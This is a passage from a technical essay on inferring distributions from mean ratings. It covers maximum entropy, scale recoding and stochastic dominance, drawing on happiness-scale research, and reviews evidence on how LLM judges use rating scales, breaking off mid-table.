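To see how much the choice can matter, suppose a judge rates 100 answers and gives five 5s, fifteen 6s, thirty-five 7s, thirty-five 8s and ten 9s. The mean label is 7.3 and the mean squared label is 54.3. One analyst learns only the mean label, and another learns only the mean squared label. Both start from a uniform distribution over the labels 1 to 10.

The first analyst gets the solution already found for an average of 7.3. It is proportional to exp(λk) with λ ≈ 0.238, and it gives a probability of 0.56 for a value of at least 8.

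The second analyst's solution is proportional to exp(μk²), and solving numerically for a mean square of 54.3 gives μ ≈ 0.0139.

| Label | Histogram | From mean label 7.3 | From mean squared label 54.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.027 | 0.053 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.044 | 0.060 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.066 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.074 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.090 | 0.087 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.114 | 0.104 |
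| 8 | 0.35 | 0.145 | 0.128 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.184 | 0.162 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.234 | 0.211 |
| P(at least 8) | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Mean label | 7.3 | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| Mean squared label | 54.3 | 59.6 | 54.3 |

The two analysts' solutions differ from each other and from the histogram. Both make 10 the most probable label, although the judge never gave a 10. In the first solution, each label is 1.27 times as probable as the one below it. In the second, the ratio grows from 1.04 between labels 1 and 2 to 1.30 between labels 9 and 10, because the gaps between consecutive squares increase.

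The second solution comes closer to the true share of ratings of at least 8, but the first is closer to the histogram across all ten labels. The relative entropy of the histogram to the inferred distribution is 0.70 for the first and 0.79 for the second.

If the analysts pool their figures, the solution is proportional to exp(λk + μk²), with new values of λ and μ. It puts most of the probability on ratings of 6, 7 and 8, gives a probability of 0.42 to a rating of at least 8, and lowers the relative entropy to about 0.02. Each analyst had mainly lacked the information that the ratings are close together, which a single average cannot provide.

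Adding still more averages eventually recovers the full histogram. The statistician Cosma Shalizi uses this fact to argue against maximum entropy as a general method in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006). Shalizi argues that an analyst with independent measurements can reduce them to a histogram without losing anything, but that any further reduction requires an assumption. An analyst who keeps only the mean assumes that it is a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that it captures everything in the data that bears on which distribution produced them. A developer with the raw ratings therefore has no reason to infer their distribution from 7.3. Shalizi contrasts this analyst with a physicist who can measure the temperature of a gas but not the speed of each molecule. Someone reading a results table that gives only averages is more like the physicist.

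### When different answers conflict

The answers 0.56 and 0.50 do not contradict each other, because the analysts started from different facts, both true of the histogram. Each inferred distribution matches the fact it came from but not the other, as the last two rows of the table show. If the first analyst learned that the mean square was 54.3, they should add that as a constraint, which would change 0.56 to 0.42.

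Suppose the labels establish only order, so that 1, 4, 9, …, 100 express quality as well as 1, 2, 3, …, 10. The first analyst describes the system's average quality as 7.3, and the second describes it as 54.3. An answer scores at least 8 in the first coding exactly when it scores at least 64 in the second, so both analysts are asking about the same event. If they also claim to have used the same fact about quality, they contradict each other, because they give that event different probabilities.

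More careful arithmetic will not resolve the analysts' disagreement. If someone shows that one coding has equal steps in quality, the other analyst has made a factual error. If nobody can show this, neither average is the average quality. The conflict also disappears if the analysts stop making claims about quality. The first analyst can then keep 0.56 as an inference about labels from the mean label, with as much confidence as the starting distribution deserves.

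### The starting distribution

Shalizi describes a case that would justify that confidence. Suppose a judge's ratings are independent draws from a distribution q, and we collect many large batches of ratings and discard every batch whose average is not 7.3. Nearly all the remaining batches have histograms close to the distribution with mean 7.3 that has the least relative entropy to q. The solution then approximates the result of an ordinary probability calculation. For a uniform q, the judge would have to pick each rating independently from ten equally likely values, and the average of 7.3 would have to arise by chance.

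A more realistic q can change the result considerably. Suppose the judge's past ratings of other systems were 10% 5s, 25% 6s, 35% 7s, 25% 8s and 5% 9s, with a mean of 6.9. Raising the mean to 7.3 requires λ ≈ 0.38, and the probability of a rating of at least 8 is then 0.45 instead of 0.56. The new estimate matches the histogram in the example because the invented past ratings have nearly the same shape. If the new system had received mostly 10s and 4s, an estimate based on the same q would have been misleading.

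The choice of q can produce any answer the average allows, from 0.1 to 0.9. If q already has a mean of 7.3, the solution is q, because its relative entropy to itself is zero.

If q gives a label zero probability, the solution does too, because it multiplies each q_k by a positive factor. With the past ratings above, no new average could lead to a prediction of any 10s, and an average above 9 would have no solution. An analyst who takes q from past ratings should therefore give some probability to labels that the judge is allowed to use but hasn't used yet.

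### The choice of categories

Starting from a uniform q still requires choosing the list of possibilities over which it is uniform. According to Shalizi, the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld showed that maximum entropy has the same problems as the principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when there is no reason to favour any of them. The best-known problem is that the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities.

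Halpern and Koller's *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* gives two examples. Suppose we know nothing about whether an object is colourful. If "colourful" is the only proposition in the language, maximum entropy gives it a probability of 1/2. If the language instead has separate propositions for red, blue and green, seven of the eight combinations of true and false make the object colourful, so the probability is 7/8. In the other example, we learn that half of all birds fly. With "bird" and "flies" as the basic propositions, an object is a bird with probability 1/2. With "bird" and "flying bird" as the basic propositions, only three combinations are possible, because a flying bird must be a bird, and the probability is 2/3.

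With ratings, too, the probability depends on which labels the judge may use. On the labels 1 to 10, a mean of 7.3 gives a probability of 0.56 for at least 8. If the judge may also give half points, the same mean gives 0.53. Rounding can explain part of that drop, since a judge restricted to whole numbers might have rounded some 7.5s up to 8. But the probability of at least 7.5 is 0.60, so neither threshold gives the original 0.56. Adding a 0 to the whole-number scale changes the probability of at least 8 to 0.57, even if the judge never uses the 0. On a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 100, a mean of 73 gives a probability of 0.50 for at least 80.

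These shifts are smaller than those from changing q, and they have a different cause from the problem with squaring. Squaring changes the numbers attached to the same ten labels, while adding half points adds new labels, which would affect the result even if every step in quality were equal.

Halpern and Koller prove that any rule of inference that is fully independent of the representation, and that ignores irrelevant information, amounts in a precise sense to *entailment*. Such a rule draws only the conclusions that are true of every distribution meeting the constraints. For an average of 7.3, it again tells us only that the probability is somewhere from 0.1 to 0.9.

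They propose to require independence only under changes of representation that make sense for the problem. An analyst might accept replacing "colourful" with "red or blue or green" but not replacing "red" with "sparrow". They use relative entropy to construct a family of rules that meet this requirement, in which the allowed changes guide the choice of starting distributions. For an LLM judge, the prompt at least lists the permitted labels, which is a reason to use those labels as the categories but not to think them equally probable.

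### Scores without a list of labels

Unlike ratings from 1 to 10, a reward model's scores can be any real number, so there is no maximum entropy distribution if all we know is the average score. For an average of 1.3, a uniform distribution from 1.3 − R to 1.3 + R has the required mean and entropy log(2R), which grows without limit as R increases. The exponential formula can't be normalised either, because the integral of exp(λr) over all real numbers is infinite for every λ.

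*Maximizing Entropy with an Expectation Constraint and One-Parameter Exponential Families of Distributions* (Neuhoff, 2024) examines when the usual solution exists, a question Neuhoff found that standard textbooks do not address. On a finite list of outcomes, some λ satisfies a single constraint. On an infinite set, there may be no such λ even if some distribution has the required mean, and Neuhoff constructs an example of this. An analyst of reward scores has to add something to the mean constraint, such as limits on the scores, a variance (which leads to a Gaussian distribution) or a starting distribution taken from past scores.

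Setting limits on the scale doesn't determine which distribution counts as uniform. Suppose the scores r lie between 0 and 2, so the Bradley–Terry strength s = exp(r) lies between 1 and 7.39. The probability of a score above 1 is 0.5 if the distribution is uniform in r, but 0.73 if it is uniform in s. Frank handles this with a factor that accounts for how a change of variable stretches or squeezes each part of the scale. With this factor, a distribution that is uniform in r has a density proportional to 1/s in s. If the analyst converts the starting distribution this way and still constrains the mean of r, relative entropy gives the same probabilities in either variable.

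## Testing whether a conclusion from mean ratings survives recoding

Hardly anyone can show that the nine steps on a judge's scale represent equal differences in quality, but a particular conclusion may hold even if they don't. When comparing two systems, we can calculate how unequal the steps would have to be to reverse the result, then ask whether a judge's steps could plausibly be that unequal. Economists who study happiness surveys developed most of the tools for this.

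### The dispute over Likert ratings

In *A Technique for the Measurement of Attitudes* (1932), Rensis Likert gave people a list of statements, each with five possible answers from strong approval to strong disapproval. He scored the answers 1 to 5 and added up each person's scores. He also tried a more elaborate method, which spaced the answers as if attitudes followed a normal distribution. The totals from the two methods correlated almost perfectly, so he recommended the simpler one.

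Likert's scale was a total score over many statements, though people now often use his name for a single question with ordered answers. A judge's overall rating from 1 to 10 corresponds to a single question, while the sum of separate marks for accuracy, clarity and completeness is closer to Likert's total.

In *Likert scales: how to (ab)use them*, Susan Jamieson (2004) restated the case against averaging to an audience of medical educators, arguing that researchers cannot presume equal intervals between the answers. James Carifio and Rocco Perla (2008) replied in *Resolving the 50-year debate around using and misusing Likert scales* that her argument confuses the answer format of one question with the scale made from many. In their view, the total can be treated as interval data, and researchers should rarely analyse single questions.

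Adding up scores from several questions helps if their steps are uneven in different places, because the distortions then partly cancel. But if every question has the same distortion, so does the total. For example, one judge marking ten criteria may well compress the top of the scale on all ten.

Geoff Norman defended averaging on other grounds in *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the "laws" of statistics* (2010). Common tests such as the t-test give accurate error rates even when the data are skewed or take only a few values, and on real questionnaire data he found that ordinary and rank correlations were nearly identical. This answers the complaint that such tests become unreliable on ratings, but it does not show that the mean measures quality. Norman accepted that conclusions about the numbers do not strictly extend to the characteristic behind them, which is also the limit of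 the test on Lord's football numbers.

Most researchers average ratings without entering the debate. *Custom scoring systems in ordinal data analysis* (Sönning, 2024) describes a review of 4,441 publications from 16 linguistics journals. The vast majority of those that analysed ratings converted them to numbers, almost always equally spaced, and only one used custom spacing. For *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018), Torrin Liddell and John Kruschke searched three leading psychology journals for articles mentioning "Likert". Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the labels as measured quantities.

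### How the spread of quality distorts the mean label

Liddell and Kruschke also showed how this can affect results. They assumed that each answer comes from a continuous latent quantity, with thresholds that determine the label. They generated data from known distributions and compared the averages of the labels with the true means.

The effect is easy to reproduce for a judge. Suppose latent quality is normally distributed and the thresholds are 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 9.5, so the judge gives a 7 to anything between 6.5 and 7.5 and a 10 to anything above 9.5.

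| Mean latent quality | Standard deviation | Mean label |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 8.93 |
| 9 | 3 | 8.25 |
| 9.5 | 3 | 8.54 |
| 10.2 | 3 | 8.91 |

The systems in the first two rows are equally good on average, but their mean labels differ by 0.68, so a comparison would show a difference that doesn't exist. The third system is better than the first but has a lower mean label. The fourth is better still, but its mean label is almost the same as the first system's, so a comparison would miss the difference. The thresholds here are equally spaced, so these errors come from the top end of the scale. When a system's quality varies widely, its answers far above 9.5 get no higher label than those just above it, while most of its poor answers still lower the average.

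Unevenly spaced thresholds can cause the same three errors. Liddell and Kruschke found that averaging several ratings does not fix these errors, and they recommend ordered-probit models, which estimate the thresholds from the data. Their finding weakens Carifio and Perla's defence of the total.

### Bond and Lang's reversal

Liddell and Kruschke knew the true means because they had chosen them. With real ratings, the means depend on how one chooses to measure the latent quantity. Bond and Lang argue in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (working paper 2014, journal article 2019) that this dependence makes it almost impossible to rank two groups by average happiness.

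One of their examples is Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment with families in public housing in poor areas. It gave some families a voucher to rent a home in an area with little poverty, and gave a control group none. Years later, interviewers asked participants whether they were "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy".

Each answer covers a range of happiness, so Bond and Lang place the boundaries between answers at 0 and 1 and fit a normal distribution to each group. The voucher group has a mean of 0.60 and a spread of 0.63, and the control group has a mean of 0.44 and a spread of 0.79. The voucher group seems happier on average.

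The difference in spread, however, makes the two cumulative distributions cross, at a happiness of 1.20. Above that point the control group has the larger share of people. Writing F for the share of a group at or below a given level u, the lead of the voucher group is

mean(voucher) − mean(control) = ∫ (F_control(u) − F_voucher(u)) du.

The integrand is negative between 1.20 and the far upper end. Stretching the happiness scale above 1.20 by a factor γ, while leaving everything below unchanged, doesn't change anyone's rank or answer, because everyone above 1.20 was already "very happy". But it multiplies the negative part of the integral by γ, and for a large enough γ that part outweighs the rest, so the control group has the higher mean.

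A smooth change of scale can do the same. Replacing u by exp(cu) turns a normal distribution with mean μ and spread σ into one with mean

exp(cμ + c²σ²/2).

This expression depends on the spread as well as the mean, and the spread matters more as c grows. At c = 1 the voucher group still leads, 2.22 to 2.14. At c = 1.33 the groups are tied, and above that the control group leads. If the group with the higher mean also has the larger spread, the increasing function −exp(−cu) reverses the order instead.

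Two estimated spreads are almost never exactly equal, so fitted distributions of this kind almost always cross, and some increasing function will then reverse the order of the means. The effect on country rankings is large. When Bond and Lang vary the skew of the happiness distribution, Ghana goes from the happiest country in their data to the third least happy, while Great Britain stays between second and eighth.

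### When no recoding can reverse a comparison

An order-preserving change of scale cannot reverse a comparison of means when the cumulative distributions do not cross. One distribution has *first-order stochastic dominance* over another if its share above every level is at least as large as the other's, and larger for at least one level. Its mean is then higher under every strictly increasing change of scale.

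For labels, the check needs only the two histograms. Let d_k be the first system's share of ratings of at least k, minus the second system's share. If f(k) is the number that replaces label k, the formula for the mean in terms of thresholds gives

difference in means = Σ (f(k) − f(k−1)) · d_k, summed over k = 2, …, 10.

Every step f(k) − f(k−1) is positive. If no d_k is negative and at least one is positive, the first system has the higher mean under any recoding. If some are positive and others negative, a recoding with large enough steps where d_k is negative puts the second system ahead. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) prove this in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* and extend it to regressions, where one regression for each threshold replaces d_k.

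Their leading example uses American surveys from 1973 to 2006. As income per head rose, the share of "very happy" people fell, but so did the share of "not too happy" people, at about half the rate. Average happiness therefore fell when the answers were coded 1, 2 and 3. It would have risen if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" were more than 2.11 times the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". But no coding makes the rise statistically significant, so a reversal of sign need not be good evidence for the opposite conclusion.

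Bond and Lang would not accept dominance in the labels as sufficient. In their example, 55% of each group are "not too happy". In the first group, 25% are "pretty happy" and 20% "very happy"; in the second, the figures are 30% and 15%. The first group dominates, yet normal distributions fitted to these answers give it the lower mean, −0.18 against −0.14. Its distribution has to be wider to fit its larger share of very happy people, which also places its unhappy people lower on the happiness scale.

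Such a reversal depends on differences within a response category, which the survey doesn't measure. Kaiser and Vendrik call such reversals highly speculative. Bond and Lang themselves say they are sometimes inclined to accept dominance in the answers as the criterion for policy. For judge ratings, dominance in the labels implies higher average quality only if each label corresponds to the same average quality in both systems.

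### How unevenly people use rating scales

Many comparisons of histograms will fail the dominance check, and the next step is to ask which recodings are plausible. The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* raises Michell's question about feelings, which is whether their intensities differ by definite amounts at all. Bond and Lang make a similar point in response to an experiment by the economist Andrew Oswald, in which people rated their own height from 0 to 10 and the ratings rose roughly in line with actual height. They reply that height has an agreed measure, but with happiness it is as if nobody could agree whether to use centimetres or the logarithm of centimetres.

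In *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (and Other Subjective) Scales* (2020), the philosopher Michael Plant grants the difficulty but thinks equal steps are likely in practice. He argues that people answering a survey want to be understood, so they look for the interpretation that others will expect. Evenly spaced numbers make equal steps the obvious choice. This argument is about human communication, and experiments are needed to test whether it also applies to a model that predicts tokens.

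Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, have since collected direct evidence from people. To measure unevenness, they scale the steps between neighbouring labels to sum to 1, then divide the standard deviation of the steps by its largest possible value. The resulting *cost* C is 0 when the steps are equal and 1 when a single step covers the entire scale. Squaring the labels 1 to 10 has a cost of 0.17.

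In April 2026 Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 adults in Britain and the United States to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Each respondent then saw a slider for every label, placed at random along a line, and moved the sliders to show how far apart the labels had seemed when answering. Kaiser and Lepinteur corrected for people who had not moved the sliders far enough, and treated a respondent's steps as equal if the sliders were nearly evenly spaced and the respondent confirmed intending this. Among the 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average departure from equal steps (the "cost") was 0.174, compared with about 0.3 for random positions.

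Other methods mostly gave lower figures. Comparing people's ratings of their own height with their actual height gave 0.14, and asking people directly for the size of each gap gave 0.12. Weight was an exception, at 0.17 in one survey and 0.24 in another. Kaiser and Lepinteur take 0.15 to 0.20 as the plausible range for the average departure from equal steps.

That range describes an average over many people. About 36% of respondents had equal steps, roughly another third had a cost below 0.2, and around three in ten had a cost above it. With a single judge, there are no differing respondents to average over, so 0.2 is too strict a limit unless there is evidence about that judge.

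### What happened to published results

Kaiser and Lepinteur then reran 1,610 regressions from 73 economics papers on wellbeing, with 28,522 coefficients. Each coefficient measures how much the average rating changes with another variable, such as income. If every increasing recoding is allowed, about 60% of the coefficients can change sign. When recodings are limited to a cost between 0.15 and 0.20, the share falls to 25%. Almost none of the results that the papers discussed and that were significant at the 5% level could be reversed within that limit.

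The size of an estimate relative to its standard error best predicted whether its sign would survive recoding. Effects from natural experiments were also harder to reverse than those of ordinary personal characteristics. Signs could also reverse outside wellbeing research. In 16 papers from the five leading economics journals that used scales for trust, attitudes to risk and politics, between 44% and 58% of coefficients could change sign under some recoding, depending on the subject.

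Statistical significance was less robust to recoding. About 85% of results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 could lose significance under recodings in the plausible range, while 95% of those with p-values below 0.001 stayed significant under every recoding.

Recoding changed the relative sizes of effects the most. Economists divide the effect of unemployment on life satisfaction by the effect of income to estimate how much money would make up for losing a job. In American survey data with 1.2 million responses, treating the steps between answers as equal gives about $226,000 a year for someone with the median income. Recodings that depart from equal steps by up to 0.2 on the cost measure give $186,000 to $312,000, though none changes the sign of either effect.

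### Checking two systems

To apply this to a judge, we can call the system from the earlier histogram of 100 ratings P. Its mean is 7.3. System Q received ten 4s, ten 5s, fifteen 6s, twenty 7s, twenty 8s, fifteen 9s and ten 10s, so its mean is 7.15, which is 0.15 below P's. System R uses every label and has a mean of 6.4.

The check begins with the share of ratings at or above each label.

| Label k | P, at least k | Q, at least k | P − Q | Step that levels P and Q | R, at least k | P − R | Step that levels P and R |
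|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.03 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.03 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 1.03 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
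| 9 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.15 | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.15 | 2.55 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 1.21 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 1.93 |
| Sum | 6.30 | 6.15 | 0.15 | 9.00 | 5.40 | 0.90 | 9.00 |

The check ends here if the differences all have the same sign. P dominates the judge's past ratings of other systems from the earlier example, because P's share at or above each label is at least as large. But the difference between P and Q changes sign at 9, because P has fewer poor answers while Q has more excellent ones, so the check has to continue.

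The next task is to find the least uneven recoding that makes the two means equal. Write m for the average of the nine differences d_k, s for their standard deviation, and K for the number of labels. Kaiser and Lepinteur's formula for the smallest cost then becomes

C = |m| / (s · √(K − 2)).

The recoding that achieves it gives the step up to label k the size

1 − m(d_k − m) / s²,

in units where the original steps are 1. It shrinks the steps where P is furthest ahead and enlarges those where Q is ahead. (If the formula makes any step negative, the true minimum is higher, and Kaiser and Lepinteur supply an algorithm for that case.)

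For P and Q, m = 0.0167 and s = 0.0972, so C = 0.0167 / (0.0972 × 2.83) ≈ 0.06. The largest step in the levelling recoding is only 1.7 times the smallest, and exaggerating that recoding even slightly puts Q ahead. Neither system received a 1, 2 or 3, so the steps between 1 and 4 do not affect the comparison. Counting only the labels 4 to 10 raises C to 0.09, still well below what Kaiser and Lepinteur found in people.

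Claiming that P leads Q therefore requires evidence that the judge's steps are very nearly equal. Trying one or two other codings would not have reliably revealed this. Squaring the labels departs from equal steps almost three times as much as the recoding that ties the two systems, yet it leaves P ahead, 54.30 to 54.25. The comparison depends on whether the steps are uneven where the systems' ratings differ.

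R's cumulative shares also cross P's, so the order of the rating categories alone cannot settle which mean is higher here either. But here m = 0.1 and s = 0.127, and the cost is 0.28. To make the means equal, the step from 8 to 9 would have to be 37 times as large as the step from 5 to 6. That scale is almost as uneven as one with sliders placed at random, and its unevenness falls where it most reduces P's lead. Someone who knows nothing about the judge cannot rule it out, but P's lead over R has much better support than its lead over Q. It is also larger relative to sampling error, at 3.4 standard errors against 0.7.

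An expectation constraint uses the value of an average, which recoding can change much more easily than the order of two averages. If label 1 is fixed at a quality of 1 and label 10 at a quality of 10, and the steps between them are uneven with a cost of 0.174, the average in the slider experiment, then the average quality of P's answers can be anywhere from 5.6 to 9.0, depending on where the unevenness falls. P would have a higher mean than R under all of these recodings, but requiring expected quality to equal 7.3 would be wrong under most of them.

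## Checking how an LLM judge uses its scale

People can move sliders to show how far apart the labels on a rating scale seem to them. The evidence about LLM judges is less direct, and much of it concerns faults other than uneven steps between labels. To see why the difference matters, suppose three judges each rate three answers whose qualities are 5, 7 and 9 on a scale with equal steps.

| Judge | Labels for the three answers | Mean label |
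|---|---|---|
| Variable | 5, 7 and 9 on average, but often a point off | 7 |
| Severe | 4, 6, 8 | 6 |
| Uneven | 5, 8, 9 | 7.33 |

Averaging more ratings helps only with the variable judge. If its ratings of one answer have a standard deviation of 1, the mean of ten independent ratings has a standard deviation of 0.32. (Even this works less well at the ends of the scale. A judge can only err downward on an answer that deserves a 10, so the average stays below 10 however many runs it covers.)

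The severe judge rates each of these answers 1 point too low, so adding 1 to its mean gives the right result for any mix of them. Comparing two systems that it rated needs no correction. No constant corrects the uneven judge, because its mean is right for a system that produces only answers of quality 5 and 9 but a point too high for a system that produces only 7s. Collecting more ratings from it makes the mean more precise but doesn't remove this error.

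### Variation between runs

Girrbach and colleagues found random variation between ten ratings of the same answer. In the same experiment, ratings clustered near the top of the 1–10 scale. The better answer of a pair often averaged above 8, with the worse one only slightly lower.

Crowding produces ties. The researchers counted how often each judge rated the answer that GPT-4 preferred strictly higher than the other answer, and how often it rated that answer at least as high. The difference is the share of ties. On a 1–5 scale, Llama 3 70B rated the preferred answer strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so 42.5% of pairs were tied. On a 1–10 scale, the figures were 61.2% and 88.3%, so 27.1% were tied. But the share of pairs in which it rated the preferred answer lower rose from 7.4% to 11.7%. All twelve judges ordered more pairs correctly and more pairs incorrectly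 on the finer scale.

The ratings may be crowded because the judges are lenient, because their 8s cover a wide band of quality, or because most of the answers are good. We can't tell which from the ratings alone, so the experiment shows that ratings vary randomly but not how severe the judges are or how much quality separates one score from the next. Judges also differ in how much of the scale they use. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) points out that one model may use all five labels of a five-point scale while another effectively uses three.

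Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, collected many more ratings of fewer answers. For each of 29 questions, two small OpenAI judges compared a pair of strong answers 50 times and separately rated each answer 50 times from 1 to 10. The ratings averaged 9.3 and 9.4, and the typical gap between the two answers to a question was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yet on half the questions, at least 94% of the direct comparisons gave the same verdict. Yagubyan concludes that forcing a choice exaggerates trivial differences. The differences could also be real but hidden in the ratings because the scale stops at 10. Setting the temperature to 0 made the verdicts more consistent, but some variation remained.

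### Leniency and severity

Measuring a judge's severity requires comparing its marks with another rater's. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), twelve judges each scored 977 essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times. ENEM marks run from 0 to 1000. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below them, a range of 219 points. Yet all twelve judges had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation, so correlation doesn't measure severity.

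The offset also varied with quality. The judges averaged 62 points above the human marks on the weakest fifth of essays and 216 below on the strongest fifth, so subtracting the same offset from every rating would not correct the scores. Some of this compression may come from errors in the human marks. If those marks define the fifths, the weakest fifth will include essays that people marked too low, which even a perfect judge would score higher.

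In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of three models marked clinical answers on a 1–5 scale, about one point lower than expert panels did. The researchers corrected the jury's marks with isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing curve from the jury's marks to the experts'. This brought the average difference to zero but narrowed the spread of the jury's marks, because the low ones rose and none could go above 5.

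Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) made the broadest comparison in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* They tested 120 judge designs, combining ten models, three prompt lengths and four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100). Each design rated 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. For comparison, ten people had rated each sentence in the sentiment set and fifteen had rated each sentence in the toxicity set, from 1 to 7.

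After converting every score to the 1–7 scale, Vaugrante and Hagendorff calculated each design's *bias*, its average score minus the human average. The bias was typically only 0.11 points in size. Whether a design rated too high or too low depended mostly on the model, and changing the model shifted the bias by up to 0.39 points for sentiment and 0.53 for toxicity. Changing only the scale shifted it by up to 0.93 points. Averaging three different models cut the deviation from the human scores by more than a third, because some models rate too high where others rate too low.

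Bias measures severity, so a judge that rates too high in one part of the scale and too low in another can have zero bias and still have uneven steps. The researchers also report the average error per sentence, but that combines random variation with every other kind of error. Their tasks also had fairly clear answers, and the judges did worse on toxicity, where people disagreed more.

### Changing the digits

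Most of the effect of scale on toxicity ratings came from the range −3 to 3, on which the judges rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average. This range is 1 to 7 with 4 subtracted from each label, so switching to it should not affect a judge whose ratings depend only on position in the scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that a 0 in the middle reads as "neutral" rather than "halfway". Longer prompts that described the labels reduced the effect.

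Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested such shifts by having small models rate the coherence of summaries of news articles on four five-point scales that differ only by a constant. The table gives the rank correlation between the models' ratings and human ratings.

| Range | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
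| 1 to 5 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

The models always wrote their most probable label, so sampling can't explain these differences. A general shift in severity can't either, because it would leave every correlation the same. The digits themselves affected which summaries got which label. On the 2–6 scale, for instance, the Llama model gave mostly 4s. If the boundaries between labels move when the digits change, the spacing measured on one range may not apply to another. The experiment doesn't show how far apart the boundaries are on any of the four ranges, and it covers no model above 14 billion parameters.

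To correct for a judge's preference for certain digits, Fujinuma subtracts a smaller related model's weighted log-probabilities from the judge's, assuming both models favour the same digits. This raised the 14B model's average correlation from 0.39 to 0.44.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) varied the length of the scale instead. Six judges scored 5,497 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed. The researchers rescaled all scores to 0–1 and measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which falls if one set of scores is noisy, shifted or stretched relative to another. Agreement between a judge's own scores on the three scales averaged 0.96 for moral judgements but 0.74 for open-ended answers from the benchmark MT-Bench, where one judge's agreement was only 0.48.

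Twelve graduate students also scored 150 of the items on every scale. Their average agreed best with the judges' average on the 0–5 scale (0.85), followed by 0–100 (0.84) and 0–10 (0.81). On MT-Bench, however, agreement was highest on the 0–10 scale, so 0–5 is not the best choice everywhere. The students also agreed with one another least on 0–10, so some of the difference between scales may come from the students rather than the judges.

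These results show that scores on different scales are not interchangeable, but they do not identify the cause. The judges ran at temperature 1, so some of the disagreement may be run-to-run variation that would occur even on an unchanged scale. Perfect agreement across scales would not prove equal spacing either, because a judge that compressed the top of every scale in the same way would still give matching scores.

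### Ways of getting one number

An evaluator can get a number from a judge in several ways. One is to compute the probability-weighted score, or weighted mean. Another is to sample a single label, or to average several samples for a steadier score that approaches the weighted mean. Sampling at temperature 0 gives the mode, which is the most probable label. The evaluator can also use the median, which is the lowest label at which the cumulative probability reaches one half.

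The choice of method can decide which answer wins. Suppose a judge has these probabilities for two answers, X and Y.

| Label | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Mode | 7 | 6 |
| Median | 7 | 7 |
| Mean | 7.20 | 7.15 |
| Mean if the 9 counts as 10 | 7.20 | 7.35 |

X has the higher mean if the steps are equal. If the step from 8 to 9 is twice as large as the others, so that a 9 counts as 10, Y has the higher mean. Making that step just over a quarter larger would be enough to put Y ahead. So comparing even two answers by their weighted means assumes equal spacing. The mode and median of a single answer avoid this assumption, because they stay on the same labels if the numbers change but their order doesn't, but averaging modes or medians over many answers brings it back.

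The method also determines which quantity an expectation constraint applies to. If half a system's answers are like X and half like Y, the average is 6.5 using modes, 7 using medians and about 7.18 using weighted means. Only the average of weighted means is the expected value of a label sampled from the judge. Analysts who treat an average of modes as that expected value impose the wrong constraint, even if they make claims only about labels, not quality.

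Temperature has a similar effect. Lowering it shifts probability toward the most probable labels, so the mean of Y's sampled labels falls from 7.15 at temperature 1 to about 7.0 at 0.7 and exactly 6 at 0.

To avoid a long scale, Girrbach and colleagues asked the judge whether an answer was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score. Most of these probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and they tracked ratings by people and GPT-4 much less well than the weighted mean did.

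### The mean against the mode

There is good evidence that the weighted mean works well for choosing between two answers. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared it with the mode for four judges on two benchmarks where people had marked the better of two answers. They tested separate ratings and side-by-side judgements, with and without written reasoning. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 cases.

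For separate ratings from 1 to 9 without reasoning, these were the results on the larger benchmark, RewardBench. A tie counts as half right.

| Method | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Needs equal steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 84.0% | 72.2% | no |
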